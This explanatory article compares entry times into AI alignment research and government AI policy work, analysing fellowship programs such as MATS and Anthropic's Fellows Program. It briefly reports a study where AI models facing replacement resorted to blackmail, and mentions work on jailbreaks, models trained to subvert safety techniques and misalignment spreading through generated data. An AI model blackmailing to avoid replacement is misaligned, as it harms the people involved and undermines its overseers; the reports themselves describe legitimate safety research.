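# How quickly people enter technical alignment research and government AI policy work

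## The two careers and what counts as entering them

Technical alignment researchers work on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. Government AI policy work means shaping or carrying out AI policy in a paid job at a legislature, ministry, agency or public institute. It is part of the wider field of AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. Both careers attract people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI, including deliberate misuse and the loss of human control over AI systems.

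A software engineer or mathematics graduate might retrain for alignment research or move to a capital city and look for AI policy work. Someone in that position wants to know how long each would take. The common answer is that entering research takes one to two years, while getting a government policy job takes many years of working up through the public service. To test that answer, it helps to know what the jobs are and what counts as entering them.

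### What an alignment researcher does all day

Most of the work consists of experiments on existing AI models. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advert from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the post as building and running machine-learning experiments to understand and steer powerful AI systems. Another Anthropic advert, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, lists more specific tasks. One is to test a safety technique by training a language model to subvert it. Another is to build tools that measure how well AI-written jailbreaks work (prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse). The same person might also write test questions about a model's reasoning, or run experiments in which several AI systems learn side by side by trial and error.

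Technical alignment research has several branches. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to find out why it does what it does. Evaluators test whether a model is capable of something dangerous, and whether it would do it. Oversight researchers look for ways to supervise systems whose work a person can't easily check. A smaller group of theorists prove theorems about the properties a safe algorithm should have, or reason about systems that nobody has built yet. Theorists have fewer jobs to apply for, according to *AI safety technical research*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact work.

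An alignment researcher's day sounds much like a day in any computational science. In *What is it like doing AI safety work*, the researcher Scott Emmons divides the job into research proper (brainstorming, programming, writing, working with collaborators), reading papers to keep up, administration, and service such as reviewing papers. Another researcher there alternates between working on a problem and asking whether the work is getting anywhere, and warns that writing code can feel productive when it isn't. In *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, someone who switched into the field notes that researchers now write code with language models all the time. Some training programs still make applicants code without one in interviews.

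Employers use two main job titles. Research engineers build systems and scale up experiments, while research scientists more often frame hypotheses and write papers. *An Outsider's Roadmap into AI Safety Research* (2025) finds the line between them fading, because the work needs people who can debug a training run and explain why it was worth doing. How quickly someone can enter depends more on rank than on title. Contributors carry out research, while leads propose projects, manage a team and set direction. 80,000 Hours reports that the great majority of leads have a PhD. Google DeepMind's safety team once gave a much lower bar as a rough test for its engineers, which was being able to reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours.

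Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, and in university groups at Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge and elsewhere. Governments also hire technical people. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, and the European Commission (2026) expects about 40 openings for contract staff during 2027 in its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. The Commission is looking for technology specialists, among others, and one of the two units doing most of the recruiting is the AI Safety unit.

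### What government AI policy staff do all day

People in government AI policy work write and talk, mostly so that someone more senior can decide or speak. Anna Nickelson, a roboticist, spent a year from January 2025 in the office of US Senator Ben Ray Luján through TechCongress, a program that places technologists in Congress. She spent most of her time on committee hearings. According to her *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, each briefing memo took two to five days. She and her colleagues researched the topic and the witnesses, met constituents and interest groups, summarized their findings in a few pages, and then wrote questions that the senator could ask and have answered within five minutes. She spent the rest of the year on draft bills, oversight letters, talking points and closed-door meetings with chief executives. News could disrupt any day's plans, as the theft of $400,000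 worth of lobsters once did. Besides AI, she worked on broadband, telecommunications and privacy.

Work in an agency is steadier. The U.S. Department of State advertised for an AI policy officer to receive and route requests, analyze political and economic reporting, write memoranda with recommendations, and coordinate with embassies and other agencies. Elsewhere in the federal government, AI staff often write the rules for their agency's own use of AI and check systems for bias, privacy and security problems, according to Go Government's careers page *Artificial Intelligence*.

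Two British adverts show the same job at different levels. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) advertised for a *Policy Advisor* at £36,735 to £43,020 a year to draft briefings, help manage contracts, and plan consultations on subjects such as deepfakes. It wanted clear writing and sound analysis, listed exposure to AI as desirable, and did not list a degree. DSIT's *AI Industry Opportunities Senior Advisor* role, one level up, paid £44,620 to £52,090. It combined trend analysis, meetings with AI companies and advice for ministers, and required a counter-terrorist check.

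80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes several groups of employers in the United States. The White House has offices that advise the president on science, budgets and national security. Agencies employ both political appointees, who set direction and leave when the administration does, and civil servants, who stay and carry out policy. In Congress, a lawmaker's personal staff handle every issue that reaches the office, while committee staff specialize and do more of the drafting of laws. State governments also hire, as do contractors such as RAND that do research for federal agencies.

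Some jobs combine elements of both careers. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* covers people who work out, for instance, how to define a "high-performance" chip so that an export rule covers the intended chips. After the US restricted chip exports in October 2022, Nvidia needed only months to release a chip for Chinese customers that fell just under the threshold. Writing a better definition is policy work that requires technical knowledge. Conversely, a scientist who evaluates models at a government institute does research but works for the state. It makes sense to class that scientist as a researcher when considering training, but the employer also matters when considering speed of entry, because the scientist has to get through a government's hiring process.

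### The claim about speed, and four things it could mean

The evidence usually offered for the claim is advice, which is less precise than the claim itself. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells newcomers to expect about a year of study and job hunting. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but the same guide warns that others may first need several years to build their skills. Experience doesn't necessarily make the move easy. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' work experience called it the most complicated career change they had made.

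For government work, 80,000 Hours advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because it "usually takes a long time to get a senior role". The guide gives no number of years. It is also describing the time to a senior role, while the research advice describes the time to a first job. That difference alone could explain much of the apparent gap between the two careers.

"Entering" a career can mean at least four things: getting into a training or placement program, starting a first full-time paid job, getting a permanent job, or reaching a job with real influence over decisions. One person might go through a research fellowship (a paid placement of a few months under a mentor), while another might apply directly to a ministry.

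| Time from first serious application to... | Researcher | Policy official |
|---|---|---|
| a place in a program | 4 months | none needed |
| a first full-time paid job | 14 months | 9 months |
| a permanent job | 30 months | 9 months |
| a job with real say | 6 years | 8 years |

In this made-up example, comparing the researcher's 14 months with the official's eight years makes research look almost seven times as fast, but those figures measure different milestones. The official gets a first job five months sooner, while the researcher gains influence sooner, though by a much smaller ratio. Anyone who picks a different milestone for each career can get nearly any result they like. Timings for real programs come later.

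A place in a program can look a lot like a job. Nickelson, for example, worked in the Senate for a year and did what Senate staff do. Research fellows also do real research, usually for pay, so if the Senate placement counts as a job in a comparison, the research fellowship has to count as one too, or both have to be left out.

Having a permanent job is a poor test of having entered, because many established people don't have one. The AI Office's 2027 openings are for contract staff, and the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a notice for a post in the same office, describes fixed-term contracts of generally six years at most. US political appointees leave when the president does. Even a secure post can be moved to another department. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported the British government's July 2026 announcement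 that it would scrap DSIT. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute are moving to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. DSIT kept recruiting, and told candidates that their jobs would move to one of the new departments.

Many people who worry about AI ultimately want real influence over decisions, and some posts that offer it do require seniority. The U.S. Department of State opened its AI post mainly to its own staff and required a year of experience equivalent to grade 12 on the 15-grade federal pay scale. For a post supporting ministers directly, the AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* specifies "a seasoned Whitehall operator", meaning someone who already knows how British central government works. Research careers also have stages, and a PhD is one of them. But influence depends on more than rank. *The US AI policy landscape*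 stresses that particular people in particular places make AI policy. Junior staff in the right office can matter a good deal because busy decision makers defer to whoever knows the subject. Nickelson contributed substantially to two bills within her one year. Slow advancement seems to be much more typical of agencies than of Congress.

The most useful measure for a newcomer is time to entry, which runs from a person's first serious application to their first day in a full-time paid job in the field. Both careers have such a day, and it is roughly when the person can stop living on savings. The measure leaves out earlier preparation, such as years spent learning machine learning or earning the law and policy degrees that help people get ahead in Washington. The "about a year" figure in the research advice includes some of that preparation, so it can't be compared directly with an agency's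 hiring time, which includes none.

### Acceptance, conversion and the counterfactual

Applicants need to know their chances of being accepted as well as how fast a route is, since a fast route that rejects nearly everyone helps very few people. Suppose a research fellowship gets 1,000 applications and offers 50 places, and all 50 people accept. Two years later, 40 of them hold paid jobs in the field.

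The acceptance rate is the share of applicants who are offered a place, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The conversion rate is the share of participants who hold a paid job in the field by a stated date, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The program can truthfully advertise that 80% of its fellows find jobs. It is just as true that 4% of applicants find jobs by this route, because 40 is 4% of 1,000. Somebody who already has an offer should look at the 80%, and somebody deciding whether to quit a job and apply should look at the 4%. (Even that isn't the applicant's whole chance of getting into the field, since some of the 950 people who were turned down will get in another way.)

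The share of participants who have found jobs depends on when it is measured, because people keep finding jobs for months after a program ends. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* puts the chance of getting a job after a course from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety, at around 30%. It gives no time frame, so the figure can't be fairly compared with another program's two-year figure.

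Most programs track their alumni through voluntary surveys. People with a new job to report may be more likely to answer than people still looking, which would inflate the published employment rate. For example, if 30 of 50 fellows reply and 27 of those have jobs, the program will publish 90%. If 13 of the 20 who didn't reply also have jobs, the true rate is 80%.

Even a perfect conversion rate wouldn't show how much of the result the program caused. That depends on the counterfactual, which is what a person would have done if the program or job had not existed. If 25 of the 40 employed fellows would have found similar work anyway, the program added 15 people to the field, though it may also have helped the other 25 enter sooner or do better work. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly. The nearest substitute is to check how many applicants who narrowly missed a place are working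 in the field two years later. If 30 of 50 such applicants were, the fellows' 80% rate would be much weaker evidence of the program's effect.

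## MATS: a twelve-week research fellowship and what its alumni do next

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a nonprofit fellowship in Berkeley and London that pays newcomers to do about three months of AI safety research under an experienced researcher. Many of the mentors work at the companies and nonprofits the newcomers hope to join. By August 2026, MATS counted 631 alumni. Most fellows do technical alignment research, but some tracks cover policy and governance, so any figure for "MATS alumni" includes some people in governance work.

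### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

The tenth cohort, which ran from June to August 2026, was the largest to that point. MATS opened applications on December 16, 2025 and closed them on January 18. The first form took most people an hour or two. Tests and interviews followed until March, and successful applicants heard back between mid-March and early April. Someone who applied at the deadline waited two to three months for an answer and more than four months to begin.

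MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an invitation to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

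These counts warrant some caution because they come from an unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS's selection process, hosted at a separate web address from MATS's main site. The writer had MATS's internal records and calls the selectors "we", so the analysis probably comes from someone at MATS. Stray working notes, such as "Saved to project memory", suggest that an AI model produced at least some of the text. The tables are precise, but the commentary is less reliable. For example, according to the commentary, the theory and computing tracks had higher pass rates than the main experimental track at most stages, but the table shows the opposite at nearly every stage.

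A language model did the first two rounds of sorting. In the first, it went through each applicant's background, experience and motivation and removed people who clearly fell short, which was fewer than one in ten. In the second, it graded the applicants' materials against rubrics. For the experimental track, which about three quarters of applicants chose, MATS combined the grades into one score:

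score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical grade came from machine-learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant.

That last factor can substantially lower a career changer's score. Suppose two applicants both earn a 3 for research skills, one in machine learning and the other in a distant field. The factor reduces the second applicant's 3 to 1.8, which lowers their final score by 0.6. According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, applicants who reached mentor review averaged 2.46 and those who did not averaged 1.78, a gap of only about 0.7.

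MATS planned to send mentors about 600 applicants based on their scores, but 804 reached them, partly because some applicants advanced by other routes. Fourteen advanced because they did very well on a timed coding test, and another 133 because the language model had matched them to particular mentors. Some mentors also disagreed with the scores. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, runs his own selection process, and 14 of his trainees scored below MATS's cut-off, but mentors still ranked eight of them.

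Ranking by mentors was the most selective stage. Applicants chose "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, and the mentors ranked the people they wanted. They ranked 189 people, about a quarter of those who had reached this stage. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list, for an overall acceptance rate of 5.7%. The policy side of MATS was no easier to get into. The acceptance rate was 6.4% among people who ticked the experimental track and 3.8% among those who ticked policy and strategy, though applicants could tick several tracks.

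Luck matters a good deal in selection. In three earlier cohorts, the coding test predicted fairly well who got in, but it had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the fellows' work. The whole application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings. Only people who got in have ratings, so the comparison can't show how well the test keeps out the weakest coders. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes one successful application in the autumn 2026 round, after rejections from two other fellowships and from eight of the nine MATS streams the writer had tried. The writer had already finished or nearly finished three research papers in mathematics and automated planning.

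Many people apply more than once. In the summer 2026 round, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. Returning applicants made up about a quarter of the pool but almost half (86 of 188) of the ranked people whose history is known. Their earlier rounds count toward time to entry, which starts with a person's *first* serious application. Some of them may have been much stronger candidates the second time and others may just have had better luck, but the analysis can't separate the two.

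MATS doesn't require experience in AI safety, but it suggests that people who need a stronger profile join a research program such as SPAR, take a technical bootcamp, do a master's or PhD, or publish their own projects. This preparation can add anywhere from a few weeks to several years.

### Twelve weeks, and usually longer

Fellows in the summer 2026 cohort received a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and free housing, meals and travel, according to MATS. The stipend will rise to $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total, for the winter 2027 cohort, which runs from January 19 to April 10, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. The first autumn cohort was shorter, lasting ten weeks and ending on December 4, 2026. MATS added it as part of a move to three cohorts a year, which shortens the wait for people who have to reapply. Applications for summer 2027 open on December 17, and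 MATS says it regularly accepts people who have applied several times.

Fellows work full-time on a single research project. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and usually also see a research manager, who helps when a project gets stuck. They write a research plan partway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. A mentor who has watched someone work for three months knows much more about them than an interviewer does, and some streams are closely tied to hiring at the organizations behind them. In the "megastream", a coalition of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying them out before stating their preferences. MATS reports that people in this stream often end up working at those same organizations.

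About three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months, which starts roughly two weeks after the main program. Applicants need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers also judge their written work and poster without knowing who produced them. About 80% of applicants get an extension. For the winter 2027 cohort it pays $7,680 a month, or $92,160 over a full year.

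A summer 2026 fellow who applied in January and found a job as soon as the main program ended would take about eight months from application to job. A six-month extension would raise that to about fourteen months, and a twelve-month extension to around twenty. Most fellows extend, so the longer figures are probably more typical, though a fellow who gets a good offer can leave early. Extension fellows do the work of a junior researcher and can live on their funding, so they could be counted as already in the field. By the stricter measure they haven't entered it, because the funding comes from a training program and stops on a fixed date.

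### How many alumni have jobs

MATS has followed up its alumni several times. The results depend heavily on whether an independent researcher living on grants counts as employed.

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed participants in its first four programs, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied (46%), 49% were working or interning in alignment or AI control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The combined 78% overstates job placement because it includes interns and independent researchers. Independent researchers usually depend on short grants that they have to keep renewing. One alum found that way of working too stressful to continue, and another called it grueling and lonely.

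The low response rate makes the 49% figure very uncertain. About 157 people could have answered, and the 49% represents about 35 of them. The true share would be 22% if none of those who didn't reply had an alignment job, and 76% if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but the true share is probably below 49% because alumni with good news are more likely to reply.

A smaller follow-up from the same year is more useful on speed because it checked everyone at about the same point. MATS had 36 fellows in an extension that ended in July 2024, and about five months later 18 of them answered questions. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety. Most of the 18 didn't have an ordinary job. Six were independent researchers, four were doing PhDs, and three had no work. The write-up is inconsistent about how many had a post at an established organization, giving both 6% (one person) and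 about 17% (three people). Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person did join such a company, but in a technical job outside safety.

These fellows had started the main program almost a year before, and had applied before that. Well over a year after applying, at most about one in six had a salaried job at an established organization. That is much slower than a newcomer would expect from the "one to two years" advice. But the sample is only eighteen people and the results are two years old. Employers may well have hired more readily since then.

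The next survey, from late 2025, should settle that, but the only detailed account of it is in the unsigned analysis, and this is the weakest part of that analysis. MATS received 123 replies, and the table of outcomes covers 106 of them. In eight of the table's nine groups, at least 90% of respondents work at an AI safety organization, which contradicts the figure of "50–80%+" in the commentary below it.

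Other figures in the table look worse. They add up to about 86 of the 106 respondents working at frontier labs. In autumn 2025 MATS counted more than 450 participants and placed somewhat over 200 of its alumni at employers ranging from Anthropic and OpenAI to government institutes and small nonprofits, so it would be strange if four fifths of a survey's respondents worked at the labs alone. The table also includes 33 people from the summer 2025 cohort, who had only just finished the main program, and lists 32 of them as already at a safety organization. Respondents may have given their mentor's employer, or MATS itself, as their own organization, or someone may have mislabeled a column. According to the analysis, enthusiastic and successful alumni were the most likely to reply, and its results are best read as an upper limit. Errors like these make the results of little use even as an upper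 limit.

In autumn 2025, MATS publicly stated that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Its latest figure, from August 2026, is 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026. MATS gives no response rate with either number and doesn't explain whether "working" includes PhD students, grant holders or people still in the extension. If the older graduates have stayed at 80%, the 2025 graduates must be below 75%. This could be because new alumni need time to find a position, because the job market is harder, or because larger cohorts include more people who leave the field.

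If 75% of the summer 2026 fellows end up in the field, they will be about 4.3% of the people who applied. At the 2024 survey's rate of 49%, which leaves out independent researchers, the share would be 2.8%.

Even strong alumni sometimes go from one temporary position to the next. In August 2026 MATS launched a Residency of six to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. It invites applications from "MATS alumni temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", among others. Someone could in principle spend three months as a fellow, a year in the extension and another year or two as a resident, paid throughout but without a permanent job.

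### What alumni credit, and what they can't know

The late-2025 survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. According to the table, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor, and 13 one-to-one support from staff. Skills came first, so the commentary is also wrong to say that connections and résumés dominate the list and that alumni named skills less often. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* repeats this claim. The claim has some basis, since résumés, connections and references together got 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skills.

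The 2024 survey results are consistent with the table. Among alumni who had got past a first job interview, 49% thought that MATS had improved their skills and 38% that it had given them something to show employers. Only 8% thought it had made no difference to their progress. Among all alumni surveyed, 82% rated their peers as a significant part of the program's value or the most valuable part, and 72% said the same of their mentors. Complaints were rarer. One person would otherwise have spent the time getting better at coding, another had annoyed a PhD supervisor by leaving for a while, and one came away feeling that they didn't belong in the field.

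These answers show what alumni found helpful, but not how many would have become alignment researchers anyway. The most relevant survey question is about publications. Of the alumni in the 2024 survey, 78% thought that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, and 24% thought that MATS had brought it forward by at least a month. However, the 78% includes people who answered only "possibly", and the most common publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, which is very different from getting a job. Some individual stories are more convincing. One respondent was sure that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, would not exist without MATS, because its founders met there.

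Still, these are guesses by people who were strong candidates to begin with. Someone who beat 94% of the other applicants, and who had perhaps written several papers, would probably have had a decent chance of finding alignment work some other way.

MATS could readily compare its fellows with the applicants who narrowly missed out. Its selection is noisy, so the two groups must be quite similar, and in summer 2026 it had 63 people on its waiting list. So far, none of its alumni surveys has included anyone it turned down.

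## The Anthropic Fellows Program: training run by the employer

Many people who join MATS hope to work for their mentor's employer. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, the employer runs the training. Anthropic pays newcomers to spend four months on a research project supervised by its staff, and afterwards offers some of them jobs.

The program began as a pilot in March 2025. Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months, mainly mid-career technical people who wanted to move into AI safety. Anthropic now runs several shorter cohorts a year for a wider audience. In September 2026, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) recommended the program to engineering students graduating that December.

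### Four months on a project that a mentor pitched

Anthropic's researchers propose project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with their mentor. Fellows aim to produce a public result, usually a paper. According to Anthropic, they also get about $15,000 a month for computing.

Fellows who started in mid-2026 received $3,850 a week, or a little more than $65,000 for the whole program, according to *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026). Anthropic has raised the stipend to $4,615 a week, or about $78,000 over 17 weeks, for the economics and policy track starting in January 2027. Earlier cohorts received the same stipend on every track, so the other tracks probably pay this too. The new stipend is almost three times the $1,600 a week that MATS will pay its winter 2027 fellows, although MATS also provides housing and meals.

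Fellows have helped produce some well-known results. In one project, a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers unrelated to owls, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. Misaligned behavior also spread this way, even after the researchers filtered the data, but only when both models had the same base model. In another project, fellows put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at simulated firms. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, some resorted to blackmail.

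Fellows do most of this work with open-source models and publicly available tools, so they can publish it and continue it after they leave.

Not every fellow does alignment research. The program now has five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and economics and policy. Fellows on the reinforcement-learning track might build training tasks for safety or tasks that make Claude more capable. Someone who spends four months making Claude better at a commercial skill has entered the AI industry but not alignment research. Anthropic asks applicants which tracks they prefer, but by default considers them for all five.

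The economics and policy track gives people interested in governance the same quick route. In its advert for the July 2026 cohort, Anthropic (2026) suggested projects such as studying AI's effect on jobs, or finding early warning signs that AI systems are improving themselves. It welcomed policy experience but didn't require any. These fellows do governance research at a company, which is quite different from working in government.

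### Who can apply, and how many get in

Applicants need to be fluent in Python, but they don't need a PhD, earlier machine-learning work or publications. Past fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity. These requirements are a minimum, and the typical successful applicant may exceed them. In its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said strong candidates may have experience such as machine-learning research projects and open-source contributions.

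The firmest restriction is that fellows must live in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada during the program and already have permission to work there full-time. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, though it does for many of its regular employees, so an engineer in India or Brazil usually can't take part. MATS, by contrast, sponsors US visas for fellows who need them. Anthropic's fellows also have to work 40 hours a week for four months, which rules out most people who want to keep a job while they try out research. Anthropic considers exceptions to the four months case by case.

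Anthropic doesn't publish the number of applicants, and the only available figure is second-hand. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) cites a roadmap posted on LessWrong in May 2026, which put the acceptance rate near 1.6% on more than 2,000 applications. That would mean a little over 30 places, which is plausible for one cohort, but the *Map* doesn't specify which cohorts the figure covers. If the figure is roughly right, the acceptance rate is between a quarter and a third of that for MATS.

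Some people join the program after another fellowship. Pivotal, whose research fellowship typically accepts about 3% of applicants, lists Anthropic's program among the places its alumni have gone next. The time they spent in the earlier fellowship counts toward their time to entry.

The wait between the application deadline and the start of the program is fairly short. The deadline was May 3 for the cohort that started on July 20, 2026, and October 18 for the January 2027 cohort. Someone who applied at the May deadline and got a job as soon as the program ended would have taken about six and a half months. Someone who applied by January 12, 2026 for the same cohort would have taken about ten. MATS can in theory be just as fast, at about eight months, but most MATS fellows go on to an extension. Anthropic also allows extensions, and it doesn't publish how many fellows get one or how long after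 the program those who get jobs start them.

### More than 200 fellows, and a falling success rate

Anthropic has published several sets of results as the program has grown:

| Published | Research output | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Over 80% in previous cohorts produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| May to July 2026 | Over 80% in "one of our earlier cohorts" produced papers | 25–50% received a full-time offer |
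| Autumn 2026 | Over 65% of more than 200 fellows published work | Over 35% joined full-time to work on AI safety |

Both rates appear to have fallen. The fall in jobs may not be real, because the first two rows count offers and the last counts people who accepted a job in safety. If 42 out of 100 fellows receive offers, four turn them down and two take other kinds of work at the company, then 42% have received an offer and 36% have joined to work on safety, so both of Anthropic's claims are true of the same 100 people.

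The range of 25–50% is harder to interpret. It might mean that one cohort did half as well as another, or Anthropic might have chosen a vaguer figure. The number of offers also depends on how many posts the company has to fill, so an equally good cohort could get fewer offers because a team had finished hiring.

The evidence of a real fall in research output is better. In January, Anthropic gave the 80% figure for its "previous cohorts", but by May it gave that figure for only one cohort, which Rumage identifies as the first. This suggests that at least one later cohort fell below 80%. But papers take time to finish, and the total of more than 200 may include people who had only recently started. If 80% of 150 earlier fellows and 20% of 50 recent ones had published, the overall rate would be 65% without any drop in quality. "Published work" may also be a different measure from "produced papers".

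Even if the rates have fallen, the program now brings many more people into the field. Forty percent of a 15-person pilot is six people, while 35% of 200 is 70. The 70 is probably a little high, since Anthropic calculates the 35% from past cohorts only. It is still striking compared with the 2024 MATS follow-up, in which hardly any of the fellows who had hoped to join a frontier lab had done so.

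If 1.6% of applicants get in and 35% of those later join Anthropic's safety work, about one applicant in 180 gets a safety job at Anthropic through the program. Anthropic says it has helped "many more" fellows find safety jobs elsewhere, but doesn't give a number.

### How the job trial works

In its 2026 adverts for the fellowship, Anthropic said it was looking for people who would be interested in a full-time job at the company, and that strong performance might show a fellow was a good fit.

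Applicants go through reference checks, technical tests, interviews and a discussion of research. These can show whether someone writes good code and talks sensibly about an experiment, but not how they respond when, six weeks into a project, the main result turns out to come from a bug. Over four months, a mentor sees whether the fellow notices mistakes without prompting, drops an idea that isn't working, and writes up a disappointing result honestly. The mentor also learns whether the two of them can work together. This information seems worth having, since the coding test at MATS barely predicted mentors' later ratings.

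At the new rate, the trial costs about $138,000 per fellow in stipend and computing budget. If 35% of fellows join, Anthropic spends nearly $400,000 for each person it hires, before counting mentors' time. But it also gets research from the fellows who don't join, and avoids some bad permanent hires.

This also explains why the route can be fast for people without credentials. After watching someone do the job for four months, an employer has much less need for the degrees and publications it would rely on if it had only a résumé and a few interviews.

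Fellows carry much of the remaining risk. Many will have left a job or paused a degree, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee offers. By its own figures, between half and three quarters of a cohort don't get one. Those people have to start looking for work about seven months after they applied, and other employers may wonder why a company that knew them so well didn't keep them. But they have savings from a good stipend, a mentor who can recommend them and, in most cases, published research. That makes the risk reasonable for a software engineer who could easily return to industry, though it is much bigger for somebody who would lose a hard-won permanent post.

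### Senior residents, and a pilot at OpenAI

Anthropic has extended the model to more established people. In November 2026, it took applications for a Residency of six weeks, three months or six months, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. The program is for professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers, and doesn't require a background in machine learning. Anthropic wants every resident to be able to continue in AI research full-time, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

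Anthropic pays its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellows* $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. The post is for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law, who test and improve Claude's reasoning in their own field. Applicants do need a finished or nearly finished PhD, or equivalent research experience. A policy scholar who takes the post will mostly work on an AI product, at a salary few governments could match.

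OpenAI (2026) opened applications for a similar program, its Safety Fellowship, on April 6, 2026, closed them on May 3 and promised answers by July 25. It scheduled the pilot for September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, so there are no results yet. Successful applicants would start more than four months after the application deadline and finish about nine months after it. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and mentoring, and should produce something substantial, such as a paper or dataset. They have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, and the announcement did not mention jobs afterwards.

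According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced the program hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The fellowship may still be good training, but a company can pay for outside research without having many permanent safety jobs to offer fellows afterward.

### The tie to a company that builds frontier AI

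Some people who worry about AI think newcomers shouldn't train at the companies creating the danger. A fellow's first paper, first reference and many new friends will come from one such company. A fellow who hopes for a job offer also has a reason not to criticize it. And if the best way to reduce the risk is to make AI companies slow down, people who depend on those companies are badly placed to push for that.

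Readers argued about this in response to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), in which the researcher Joe Carlsmith explains a move from a large charitable funder to a job helping to design Claude's character. Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. One reader asked why someone with those views would accept Anthropic shares, which could lose much of their value if the company put safety first. An Anthropic employee replied that the shares hardly affected their own judgment, and that their colleagues, the status of the job and the wish not to upset people biased them much more. Another reader pointed out that people often don't notice what is influencing them.

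Fellows get a stipend, and Anthropic's adverts don't offer them shares, so the worry about money applies mainly to those who stay on at Anthropic. The employee's answer about colleagues and status is more troubling for the fellowship than the original question, because fellows work among the same colleagues and want the same status. Carlsmith also accepts that staff without shares might keep quiet to protect their salaries.

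Defenders mainly reply that safety work has to happen where people are building the most advanced models. Carlsmith, who also supports limits on AI development, argues with stated uncertainty that working inside such a company may be the most useful thing to do at present. The fellowship offers some evidence for this view. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of the safeguards on its riskier models. An outsider could have published the same method, but might have waited a long time for a company to use it. A critic can answer that better safeguards also help Anthropic release more powerful models.

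Whether that is a good trade depends largely on whether other companies would build the same models anyway. If they would, it helps to have careful people and tested safeguards at one of the leading companies. If Anthropic's progress speeds up the others, each good researcher it recruits may add to the problem. A newcomer doesn't have to settle this before applying, since a fellow can leave after four months with a published paper, as most do. Leaving becomes harder after accepting a job, when there are also shares to lose.

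## ARENA and LASR Labs: short courses in London

Newcomers can also train at two London programs that are independent of AI companies. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a five-week course in the machine-learning skills that safety researchers use. At LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research), small teams each write a research paper in thirteen weeks. Both take place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office where Apollo Research and other safety organizations also work.

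ARENA is by far the shortest program on the research route, but its own figures show why it isn't a five-week path into a research job.

### What ARENA teaches

ARENA's eighth round ran from May 25 to June 26, 2026. The optional first week covered the basics of neural networks, and all but two participants took it. In the second week, participants studied transformers, the design behind today's language models, and repeated experiments from well-known interpretability papers. The third week covered reinforcement learning, including how companies use people's ratings to train chatbots. In the fourth, participants built tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. In the last week, they worked on their own projects and heard careers talks from staff at MATS and Apollo Research.

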